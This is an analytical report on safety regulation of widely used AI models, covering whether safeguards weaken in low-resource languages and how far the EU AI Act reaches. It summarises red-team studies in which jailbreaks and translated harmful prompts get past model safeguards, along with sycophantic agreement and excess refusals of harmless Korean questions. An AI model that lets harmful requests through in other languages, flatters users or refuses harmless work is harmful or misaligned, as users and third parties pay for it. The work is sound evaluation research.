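# Regulating AI model safety for markets the regulator does not represent

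## Who regulates an AI model that is used everywhere?

AI safety regulation is the body of laws that set out what companies must do to keep AI systems from causing harm, including which risks to test for, what to document, and whom to inform after an accident. Parliaments and governments write these rules for their own populations. But the companies that build the most capable AI models offer the same model in most of the world, and most of their users live outside both the European Union and the United States. A regulator's *home market* is the jurisdiction whose people it answers to. An *unrepresented market* is a place where people use a model but have no say over the regulator whose rules shape it.

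Suppose a parent in Lyon asks ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, what to do about a two-year-old's fever, and a parent in Mombasa, Kenya, asks the same question. One writes in French and the other in Kiswahili, but very probably the same model answers both. A good answer would differ, because malaria occurs in Mombasa but not in Lyon, so a fever in Mombasa is a reason to get a blood test soon.

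For Lyon, at least, the European Commission, the EU's executive, might be able to make OpenAI show that it had tested ChatGPT's answer. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, explains that OpenAI must then identify and assess the risks the service poses in the EU. That assessment covers the service as a whole, so it would not prove that anyone had tested a French answer about a feverish toddler. The EU's AI Act, written for the EU's own market, places separate duties on the underlying model.

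None of this covers the parent in Mombasa. The designation applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Kenyan users do not count towards that threshold. Whether a Kenyan authority could obtain similar evidence depends on Kenyan law and on whether a company headquartered in San Francisco would have any reason to provide it.

### What a company can change from one country to the next

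A *model* is the trained core of an AI system, a very large file of numbers (called parameters or weights) that a computer uses to turn a question into an answer. A *general-purpose AI model* can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. The *product* is the app on the phone of the parent in Mombasa, which adds instructions, filters and an account system to the model. The *provider* is the company or body that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of both ChatGPT and the model inside it. A start-up in Nairobi that builds a health chatbot on someone else's model is the provider of only the chatbot, and may know little about how the developer tested the model.

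A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful output. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, for example by rewarding the model for refusing dangerous requests. Others are separate from the model, such as a filter that checks each question and answer and blocks the harmful ones. A *safety evaluation* is a structured test of what harmful things a model can do or will do, and of how well its safeguards work. In a simple version, testers write a few hundred prompts, run them through the model and grade the replies. Those prompts have to be in some language, so every model has a *language coverage*, meaning the languages in which someone has tested its safety and how thoroughly they tested it in each.

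The world has about 7,000 languages (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, 2026). Most are *low-resource languages*, which have little digital text for training and testing models, regardless of how many people speak them. Kiswahili is better off than most, and is one of the 14 languages in MMMLU, a general knowledge test that Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) uses to measure how well models work outside English. Giriama, which people speak along the coast north of Mombasa, is not included. MMMLU also tests what a model knows, so its scores are weak evidence of whether the model's safeguards hold.

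Even a safety test in Kiswahili might not cover what users in Mombasa need to ask. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of an English-language health evaluation translated into an Indian language. It may never ask about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a model could pass without being tested on a question that Indian users have. Similarly, in the fever case, a fluent Kiswahili translation of the right answer for Lyon would leave out malaria.

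A company usually offers the same model weights in Mombasa as in Lyon, because training a large model is expensive and one file can serve everybody. Those weights can still behave differently in different languages, and safeguards do vary by language. Filters are easier to vary than weights, since a company can switch one on in a single country, or train it on a few languages and run it everywhere.

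Product settings take even less work to change. They include the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, age limits, available features and complaint channels. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes a contact point for EU users, a form for reporting illegal content and a portal for EU authorities, all of which the company ties to its obligations under that law. The company asks people to write in English and uses its own tools to translate messages in other languages. Terms of use can also differ by country, both in what they forbid and in which courts hear disputes. A company can also stay out of a country altogether. OpenAI has listed Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as places where it does not operate.

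*Divisibility* is how cheaply a company can offer a safer product in one market and a less safe one in another. Safety measures are generally more divisible the further they are from the model's weights. If OpenAI makes the model itself more careful about children's fevers, the change reaches users in every country, but the company can add a new complaint form for EU users alone.

*Open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, complicate regulation. Whoever downloads one decides which filters and settings to add, if any. The only safeguards that come with the model are those the developer trained into its weights, and a skilled user can often train them out. A clinic in Mombasa that runs such a model on its own computer may have no ongoing relationship with the model's developer.

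### Where the users are

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reported in August that the app had passed a billion monthly users. The two figures can't be added to get a total, because many people use both companies' products and a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses.

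It is harder to establish how many users each country has. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person but does not give their user numbers. India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, about an eighth of the total at the time and second only to the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, and that relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia.

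The best breakdown by country comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use any generative AI product. Its estimates for the first quarter of 2026 were 17.8% for the world, 47.8% for France, 31.3% for the United States and 8.7% for Kenya. Microsoft also estimated 27.5% for the Global North and 15.4% for the Global South, which usually means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The label is loose, since it groups China, which has its own AI laws and leading developers, with Malawi.

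Although those percentages are higher for the Global North, most AI users live in the Global South. If *n* is the North's share of the world's working-age people, then 27.5*n* + 15.4(1 − *n*) = 17.8, so *n* is about 0.2. The other 80% of people, of whom 15.4% use AI, make up about 69% of all users. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives second-quarter rates of 18.8% for the world, 28.8% for the North and 16.2% for the South, which put the South's share of users at about 68%.

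The table below estimates the share outside the EU and the United States, using assumed round numbers for the population aged 15 to 64 and Microsoft's first-quarter rates. The 35% for the EU is an approximate average of the national rates, weighted by population.

| | Working-age people (assumed) | Share using generative AI | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 5.3 billion | 17.8% | 940 million |
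| United States | 220 million | 31.3% | 70 million |
| European Union | 290 million | about 35% | 100 million |
| Everywhere else | 4.8 billion | about 16% | 770 million |

On these assumptions, about 82% of users live outside the EU and the United States. By the same method, China has about 160 million users, many of whom rely on Chinese products that American and European regulators have little role in overseeing. Excluding China, the share is about 78%.

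ChatGPT alone probably leans more towards rich countries. The marketing site Airefs gives the United States 18.0% of ChatGPT's visitors in October 2026, ahead of India at 10.4% and Brazil at 5.8%, though it is unclear how good the underlying traffic data is. For the EU, OpenAI's help page reports an average of 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature, which would be about 15% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. This percentage is crude because it compares monthly users of one feature with weekly users of the whole product, and OpenAI warns against using the EU figure for anything except legal compliance. By these figures, about two thirds of users are outside the United States and the EU.

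A fair estimate is that two thirds to four fifths of weekly users live outside both the United States and the EU, though it is much safer to say only that a majority do. The United States has 18% of users, so the EU would need more than 380 million weekly users, out of a population of about 450 million, to bring the outside share below half. The outside share includes users in Britain, Japan and Canada, which have their own regulators and testing bodies.

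The figures for individual countries are less reliable, especially in Africa. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, compares Microsoft's figure of 8.7% for Kenya with a survey in which 97.5% of online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month. The two figures cover different groups, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because both could be right only if fewer than one in ten working-age Kenyans were online, and far more are. Microsoft uses data collected by its own software and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. This method is probably unreliable where most people go online by phone. Microsoft's table also gives twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Niger, the same rate in three successive periods, which looks like one regional estimate copied twelve times. The data therefore cannot show how many people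 in Niger, for example, rely on a chatbot for medical advice.

Use is uneven partly because of language. Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Better language support also seems to increase use. Microsoft links fast growth in South Korea and Japan to models that handle Korean and Japanese much better than earlier models did. If that holds elsewhere, the next large groups of users will arrive as models become fluent in their languages, whether or not anyone has evaluated the models' safety in those languages by then.

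### Whose harm, and whose obligation

Suppose the Kiswahili answer tells the parent in Mombasa to give paracetamol and wait three days, and the child has malaria. This is a *local harm*, meaning one that occurs where someone uses the model. Nobody in Lyon is worse off, but the harm can still be large because a great many parents could get the same bad answer.

Suppose that someone gets the same model to write malicious software that locks the patient records of a hospital in Lyon. This is a *cross-border harm*, one that can reach people far from the user. Help with making a biological weapon would be a more serious example. The damage to the hospital is the same whether the attacker typed in French or in Kiswahili. A regulator that thought only of its own people would therefore still want the safeguards against such requests to hold in every language, including languages that hardly anyone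 in its home market speaks. It would have no comparable self-interested reason to worry about the fever. Some harms could be either local or cross-border. A chatbot that writes scam messages in Tagalog will mostly hurt people in the Philippines, but a gang could also use it to target Filipino nurses in Dublin.

It also matters whether a company tests its model because of a legal duty or a voluntary promise. A company has a *legal duty* when a law requires it to do something and an authority can act if it does not, as with OpenAI's duty to assess risks in the EU. No authority can enforce a *voluntary promise*. The New Delhi Frontier Model Voluntary Commitments, from the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, call on providers to evaluate their models in many languages. Bhatia and colleagues stress that these commitments are nonbinding, though a company that ignores them risks its reputation.

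An *accidental benefit* is one that no law or promise requires the company to provide. For example, questions from the Commission might lead OpenAI to retrain its model to be more careful about fevers in small children. The Commission asked about answers in French, but the same weights also produce the answers in Kiswahili, so some of the extra care may carry over. The parent in Mombasa would benefit but have no claim to that benefit. If OpenAI later replaced the retraining with a cheaper filter that works only in French, the parent would lose the protection without OpenAI breaking any law or promise.

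## How much weaker are safeguards in less-tested languages?

The parent in Mombasa could get a worse answer in Kiswahili than the parent in Lyon gets in French, in any of three ways. *Harmful compliance* means that a model helps with something dangerous that it should refuse, such as writing a scam message. *False or garbled advice* could be a wrong dose of paracetamol or a paragraph that makes no sense. An answer *misses local meaning* when it is fluent and would be right somewhere else, like a reply about fever that leaves out malaria. Researchers have mostly measured harmful compliance, probably because refusals are fairly easy to count, but the other two failures matter more to a parent with a sick child.

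How much more often models comply with harmful requests in less-tested languages depends heavily on the model and the language. In early 2025, government testers found that two open-weight models did up to about 15% worse in other languages than in English. By 2026, the gap had almost disappeared for the leading American companies' models in the languages that one standard test covers. Some models still did far worse in West African languages, though tests in those languages are few and small.

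According to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), in 2023 Yong and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards, and Deng and colleagues reported a similar pattern. Companies have since released many newer models, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### The joint exercise of 2025

An *AI safety institute* (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Nine institutes and government offices, from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, jointly tested whether safeguards hold across languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) published the full results in January 2026 in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The tests are about a year older than that paper, since Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across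 Global Languages* (2025) first described them on 10 February 2025.

The testers chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They took 699 prompts from three public test sets. Of these, 251 were *jailbreaks*, meaning attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Native speakers translated the prompts or corrected machine translations. They prepared only 148 of the prompts in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi.

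Singapore's institute then ran the prompts through both models. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and marked refusals. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and could not enable or encourage harm. Human annotators checked the grades and overrode any they disagreed with.

On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Every language scored above 80% with Model A and above 60% with Model B. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15% of it. The table gives the institutes' results for each language and how often the machine judge and the humans disagreed.

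| Language | Result compared with English | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| French | About 1 point lower on average, but 8 to 10 points lower on jailbreaks | 8.3% |
| Japanese | Jailbreaks succeeded 63.7% of the time with one model (26.3% in English) and 33% with the other (23% in English) | 18.9% |
| Korean | 98 jailbreaks succeeded only in Korean, 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Mandarin Chinese | Lower with both models, which handled 65% and 67% of jailbreaks acceptably | 10.6% |
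| Kiswahili | The two models' scores differed by up to 31 points within a harm category | 5% or less |
| Malay | Generally weaker safeguards | 5% or less |
| Farsi | In 21 of 496 cases, only the English answer was acceptable | 8.9% |
| Cantonese | No clear difference | 5% or less |
| Telugu | Inconsistent, with over 75% of one model's answers in English | 15.0% |

Jailbreaks were the weakest category in every language. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. Safeguards against intellectual property violations were the strongest in most languages. Surprisingly, English did worse on privacy than other languages, about 8% below the best of them with Model A and 14% below with Model B.

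The overall gap therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Jailbreaks made up 36% of the full set. A 37-point gap on jailbreaks, like the one in Japanese with the first model, would lower the overall score by about 13 points even if Japanese matched English on everything else. That could account for most of the 10 to 15% band. None of the five categories covered medical advice, so even a perfect score in Kiswahili would not have shown that the fever answer was safe.

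### How small a gap a test can detect

Suppose that a model answers 85% of prompts acceptably in each of two languages, and testers put *n* prompts to it in each. The two measured rates will still differ a little by luck. If the samples are independent, 95% of these chance differences will be smaller than

1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / *n*).

With 100 prompts this comes to 9.9 percentage points, so a test of that size cannot reliably separate two languages less than about 10 points apart. With 699 prompts it falls to 3.7 points. An overall gap of 10 to 15 points on the full set is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap under about 8 points for Cantonese, which has 148 prompts, could be.

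By the same arithmetic, some of the results by harm type look weak. Each crime category had 100 prompts per language, so a difference of 7 or 8 points between French and Malay on violent crime could easily be chance. The 8% privacy gap with Model A is also about what chance could produce on 148 prompts, especially since it compares English with whichever language happened to do best. The 14% gap with Model B is more convincing.

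The number of prompts needed rises quickly as the gap gets smaller. Detecting a 2-point gap between two languages would take about 2,450 prompts in each, and native speakers would have to read the answers.

Testers can improve on this formula because they ask the same questions in both languages. In 127 cases, a jailbreak succeeded in only one of the two languages because the models answered differently in Korean and English. If the language made no difference, about half of those jailbreaks should have succeeded only in Korean and half only in English. Instead, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English, a split that would almost never happen by chance. This is good evidence that safeguards are weaker in Korean, at least for these two models and these prompts.

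None of these calculations account for translation or grading errors. Vij and colleagues also used a single run per language, after checking in a few languages that repeated runs gave similar results. A model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so a single run is a noisy measure of how it treats any particular question.

### Machine judges and translated questions

Researchers use models as judges because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, but these judges can miss unacceptable ones. Annotators for Japan's institute graded 800 answers in Japanese, 400 from each of two models, and found 111 unacceptable. The machine judge caught 52 of these, missed the other 59, and raised no false alarms. A tester who relied on the judge alone would have reported a failure rate of 6.5% instead of the annotators' 13.9%.

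Disagreements in the exercise most often arose over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content, which the judge often accepted. In Farsi, where refusals often begin with an explanation, the judge also missed refusals that came after the start of the answer. Another prompt asked for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted the English version, whose hero was called Caleb, but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name.

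The disagreement rates in the table suggest that a judge misses a larger share of failures in some languages than in others, so it could rank the languages incorrectly. If it missed the same share in every language, it would understate all the failure rates but still rank the languages correctly. The disagreement rates range from 5% or less to almost 19%, a wider spread than most of the safety gaps a judge would have to measure. The percentages may not all count the same thing. France's institute, for example, reported 3% disagreement on whether answers were acceptable and about 8% on whether they were refusals.

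The human grades have problems too. Farsi and Telugu each had only one human grader. South Korea used four reviewers, who often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their minds. Japan's institute pointed out that annotators could see the machine's grade and which model had written the answer. That probably pulled some human grades towards the machine's, in which case the true disagreement between humans and the machine is higher than the table shows.

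Newer judges are better, but their performance still varies by language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and South Korea's safety institute, compared 24 judge set-ups with human graders. Each set-up received a score from 0 to 1 that rewarded catching harmful answers and penalised false alarms. The three-judge panel that did best on the original English prompts scored 0.88 on them, but only 0.75 on prompts rewritten in Korean for a Korean setting. The study used a different panel, which included a Korean model and performed more evenly across versions of the prompts.

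Translation can also change what a test measures. One English prompt in the joint exercise asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used an ordinary word for "copy", so a model that helped with the Malay request had done nothing obviously wrong. Translators had instructions to leave names such as Jane Smith unchanged, so many prompts mixed two languages in a way that real users might not. Local law also affects what a test measures. Canada's annotator noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" did not test copyright safeguards in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

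Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of language from that of setting. They wrote versions of 670 prompts in English and Korean, each with either American or Korean institutions and places, and kept the harmful aim the same. Changing the setting from American to Korean lowered the models' average harm score by about 4 points. They note that CAGE, another Korean benchmark, found the opposite, with models doing worse on culturally adapted prompts than on direct translations. A translated American test may therefore overstate or understate how harmfully a model responds to local prompts, and it is hard to know which in advance.

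### Why safeguards weaken

A model might fail on a Javanese prompt because its safeguards are weak in general, because they are weak in Javanese, or because something is wrong with that prompt in Javanese. A simple failure rate mixes these together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that distinguishes the ability of a pupil from the difficulty of a question. In their version the "pupil" is a model and a correct answer is a safe one:

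P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The opposing terms measure difficulty, where β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ is how much harder the language makes prompts in general, and τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language. The term α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. If a model refuses a prompt in English but answers it in Javanese, the sizes of these three terms indicate whether to retrain the model in Javanese or look more closely at the prompt.

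Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a public set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. They tested 61 configurations of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, varying how random the output was. Most of the models were the companies' smaller and cheaper ones. They ran each prompt in each language ten times per configuration, and GPT-5.2 graded the roughly 1.9 million answers.

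Between 2.3% and 28.1% of answers were unsafe, depending on the configuration. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as older studies would predict. But English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts, 15.4% of Javanese ones and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The count of 22 somewhat overstates the pattern because it includes the same models several times, but with one setting per model, English was still the least safe language for 6 of 16 models.

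A model can look safe because it did not understand the question. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok for this and found that misunderstanding explained only 2.2% of the answers they examined, far too few to produce the reversal. They do not know what caused it. The prompts were written in English, so they might work better in English, but a second test set built differently gave a similar count, with 22 of 53 configurations least safe in English.

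Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of a particular prompt in a particular language, but it accounted for some of the most extreme cases. In Bengali, a question about which drugs to sell to children became a question about medicine, so some of the "unsafe" answers may have been reasonable. Native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11% of them, though the set's creators had described it as natively translated.

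Culture probably plays some part. The native speakers reviewed 30 extreme prompts with perfect translations and judged that 12 either referred to something foreign to speakers of the language, such as American social security numbers, or sounded less threatening in it. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues call this explanation plausible rather than proven. The extra difficulty was most common in the lowest-resource languages, affecting 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, against 17% to 27% in the other seven. It was greatest for theft and other physical crimes. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between attempts, which is a reason to distrust single-run tests in the languages that testers have covered least.

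The GPT-5.2 judge agreed with one human evaluator on 93% of a sample of 300 answers and with the other on 97%. Agreement was perfect for Swahili, but the sample had only 30 Swahili answers and the evaluators used Google Translate to read them. I put more weight on the comparison between three machine judges, whose agreement was lowest in Javanese.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found a signal of harmfulness in models' internal activity in lower-resource languages, even where the models failed to refuse. This suggests that the models register the harm to some degree but don't act on it. The signal was weaker in these languages, and when the researchers strengthened it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, refusals recovered. If larger models work in the same way, developers may be able to fix much of the problem without collecting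 huge amounts of new text in every language. They would still need enough tests in each language to know whether the fix had worked.

### Is the gap closing?

For leading models, safeguards in widely tested languages are probably about as strong as in English. Lee and colleagues repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and found that the gap between English and low-resource languages had largely closed. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied with harmful requests in those languages at rates within about 1% of the English rate.

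The newer models also did better in their main experiment, which tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,235 prompts about weapons, terrorism, crime and sensitive information. On the prompts that did not depend on a country, 12 of the 14 gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. Their harm scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were about 10 points lower in Korean on average.

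Part of that difference came from the test itself. The red-teamers who wrote the attacks had refined them against American models, and the attacks may have lost force in translation. When Lee and colleagues switched to plain requests of one or two sentences, the average difference between the languages shrank to about 1 point. The closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, but the five general-purpose open-weight models complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points, so the older pattern persists for open-weight models.

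Models' extra caution in Korean also meant that they refused more harmless questions, in some cases up to about twice as many as in English. This caution would improve a score that counts only harmful answers, but Korean speakers with innocent questions would be worse off.

*LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages. With only 14 prompts in the test, chance alone could produce a gap of around 30 points. The measured gaps of 35 to 55 points are larger than that, so the safeguards are probably weaker in these languages, but how much weaker is very uncertain.

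*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports on Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini's failure rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. The failure rates of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B were each 15 percentage points higher in Pidgin than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly safer in both languages than in English, so safeguards are not always much weaker in languages with little digital text. Failure rates are hard to compare across studies. GPT-4o Mini failed on at most 6.6% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts in any of their ten languages, but on 18% of the English prompts in the Nigerian study.

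These African results come mostly from older or cheaper models, whereas the most reassuring results come from the leading companies' models in languages that MultiJail covers. Together, they don't show that the gap has closed everywhere. MultiJail has also been public for years, so companies may have trained their models on it or on similar prompts, and that training may not have helped Yoruba speakers. A study of the best current models in Yoruba, Hausa or Somali, with several hundred prompts in each language and native speakers as graders, would settle much of the uncertainty. None of the studies here does that, and none covers the newest models on sale in December 2026.

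The industry still treats the problem as open. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages. The paper concerns cross-border harms from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from serious cyberattacks.

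The safety institutes have not repeated their 2025 test on newer models. Their later joint exercise tested AI *agents*, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with two models as agents, two as judges, and human annotators to check them. The exercise was mainly meant to teach the institutes how to run such tests, so it provides little evidence on whether the gap is closing. It dates from July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no later exercise published by the institutes.

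### Wrong advice and missed local meaning

A model that does not understand a harmful request often gives a harmless answer, which many tests count as safe. In the Nigerian study, an older open model called Aya 101 looked 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English, but only because it understood so little Yoruba. One model in the joint exercise, asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's parent, replied with a jumble about a village in the United States and a film star. Annotators labelled many such answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. Canada's Telugu annotator asked whether these answers might be more dangerous in real life than the label suggests. The annotator thought the safest reply to most of the Telugu prompts would have been that the model did not understand the language, but the models almost never gave that reply.

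Many answers were not in the user's language. One model replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts, and 62% of the answers in one part of the Japanese test were in English. These answers may pass a test for harmful compliance, since a refusal in English stops a criminal as well as one in Japanese does, but they are of little use to a parent who cannot read English.

Fluent answers can be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. When the prompt asked how to deal with a neighbour making unlicensed guns, the English answer advised the user to avoid direct contact and tell the authorities. The Farsi answer was similar in many respects but suggested talking to the neighbour, and the machine judge accepted it. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual safety tests for measuring safety only by whether a model refuses, which misses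 cases where it goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. If the parent in Mombasa writes that the fever is surely just teething, a model that agrees puts the child at risk, even though there was no request to refuse.

Filters outside the model do not solve this. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a paper on Southeast Asia, notes that most safety filters are designed mainly for English, that multilingual ones usually learn from translated examples, and that even the best lack the cultural knowledge some local cases require. In the joint exercise, South Korea's reviewers found that models wrote fluent Korean but sometimes gave vague or generic answers to questions about Korea.

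Nobody has measured these failures across enough languages and years to say whether they are becoming rarer. Models have become more fluent, which should reduce garbled answers. But readers may trust a fluent answer more, even when it is wrong.

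## Does the EU AI Act require testing for people outside the EU?

The EU AI Act does not require anyone to test AI models for the benefit of people outside the EU, and it does not specify any language in which companies must test. However, developers of the most capable models probably do have to check that users cannot get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon by switching to Kiswahili, because the harm could reach Europe. They have no comparable duty to check a model's answers to a parent in Mombasa who asks about a fever.

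The Act has separate rules for models and for *AI systems*, which are finished products such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Its most detailed requirements are for *high-risk* systems, which include many hiring tools and some AI in medical devices. Among providers of general-purpose models, those with the most capable models have the strictest duties.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk requirements and ban some further uses of AI, but did not change the Act's geographical reach.

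### Foreign companies and foreign users

According to the amended text of *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. It also applies to companies outside the EU if someone in the EU uses their AI system's output. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, therefore has duties under the Act. But this doesn't necessarily mean that the Act protects OpenAI's users outside the EU.

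The European Commission's *Recital 22*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the Act's articles, gives the reason for the rule on output. Its example is an EU company that hires a contractor abroad to run an AI system on data from the EU and send back the results. According to the recital, the rule is meant to stop European companies from escaping the Act through such outsourcing and to protect people "located in the Union".

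The Act's definitions are also limited to the EU. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, "placing on the market" means making a product available for the first time on the Union market, so a sale in Nairobi does not count. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to protect against the harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union", and the only affected people Article 2 lists are those located in the Union.

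This wording also leaves a gap in Europe's protection. A developer that sold a model everywhere except the EU would owe none of the Act's duties on general-purpose models, even if a user in Mombasa used the model to write malicious software that attacked a hospital in Lyon. The rule on output covers AI systems but not the models inside them. Even if it covered models, it would fit this case poorly, because Recital 22 refers to output intended for use in the Union, which hardly describes malicious software from a chatbot sold only outside the EU.

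### A hiring tool in Germany and Kenya

The Act comes closest to requiring local tests in its rules on data. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data a provider uses to train and test a high-risk system must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used. The data must also be representative enough for the system's purpose, including of the people it will assess.

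Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, authorities must presume that a system meets the geographical requirement if its provider has trained and tested it on data that reflects the intended setting.

This rule would be useful in Kenya if it applied there. A tool that sorts patients by urgency on the Kenyan coast should not be trained only on data from patients in France, who rarely have malaria. But the rule depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Providers therefore have a good deal of control over which places the rule covers.

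Suppose a German firm makes a tool that ranks job applicants and sells it only to employers in Kenya. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. But the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply, even though the firm is German, because it has not put the tool on the EU market and nobody uses the tool's output in the EU. The firm could train the tool on German CVs and never check how it ranks graduates of Kenyan universities without breaking the AI Act, though it might break Kenyan law.

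The answer could change if the firm kept the software in Berlin, ran it there and sent each Kenyan employer a ranked list. The Act also covers *deployers* in the Union, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. A provider that supplies a system for its own use in the Union "puts it into service", which is enough to trigger the high-risk requirements. The intended setting would then be Kenya, so the data would have to reflect conditions there. EU law might therefore protect the same applicants if the firm sells a service but not if it sells software. Lawmakers probably did not have this difference in mind.

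Now suppose the firm sells the tool in both Hamburg and Nairobi. The tool is on the EU market, so it has to meet the data requirements, but it is less clear whether those requirements cover its use in Kenya. If the firm's brochures offer the tool to employers in Germany and Kenya, then on a literal reading both countries are part of the intended setting. Neither the definition of intended purpose nor the geographical requirement has an explicit territorial limit. Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, again without specifying where those people must be.

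On the other hand, the firm has these duties only because it sells in the EU, and the Act's stated purpose is to prevent harm there. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, that the intended setting means the setting within the EU. The question may never reach a court, because the firm could, at very little cost, issue a European edition whose instructions mention only European employers. A German authority with limited staff would also have little reason to ask for test results from Nairobi.

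Kenyan employers may still get a better tool as a side effect of the German tests. If the firm finds that its software marks down women who have taken career breaks, and fixes this for users in Hamburg, the fix may also benefit users in Nairobi. But a bias involving Kenyan surnames or schools might not show up in the German tests.

The requirements could more directly protect people in Kenya who apply for jobs in the EU. If a hospital in Hamburg uses the tool to recruit nurses from Mombasa, it uses the output in Germany, and the people the tool assesses include Kenyan nurses. A provider that markets the tool for international recruitment would need data that represents them. These nurses would not have this protection if they applied to a hospital in Mombasa that used the same software.

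### When the high-risk requirements begin

Even German applicants cannot rely on these requirements yet. The 2026 amendments delayed the requirements for hiring tools by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the recitals, this was because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities. The table shows the main dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
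|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, for example on social scoring |
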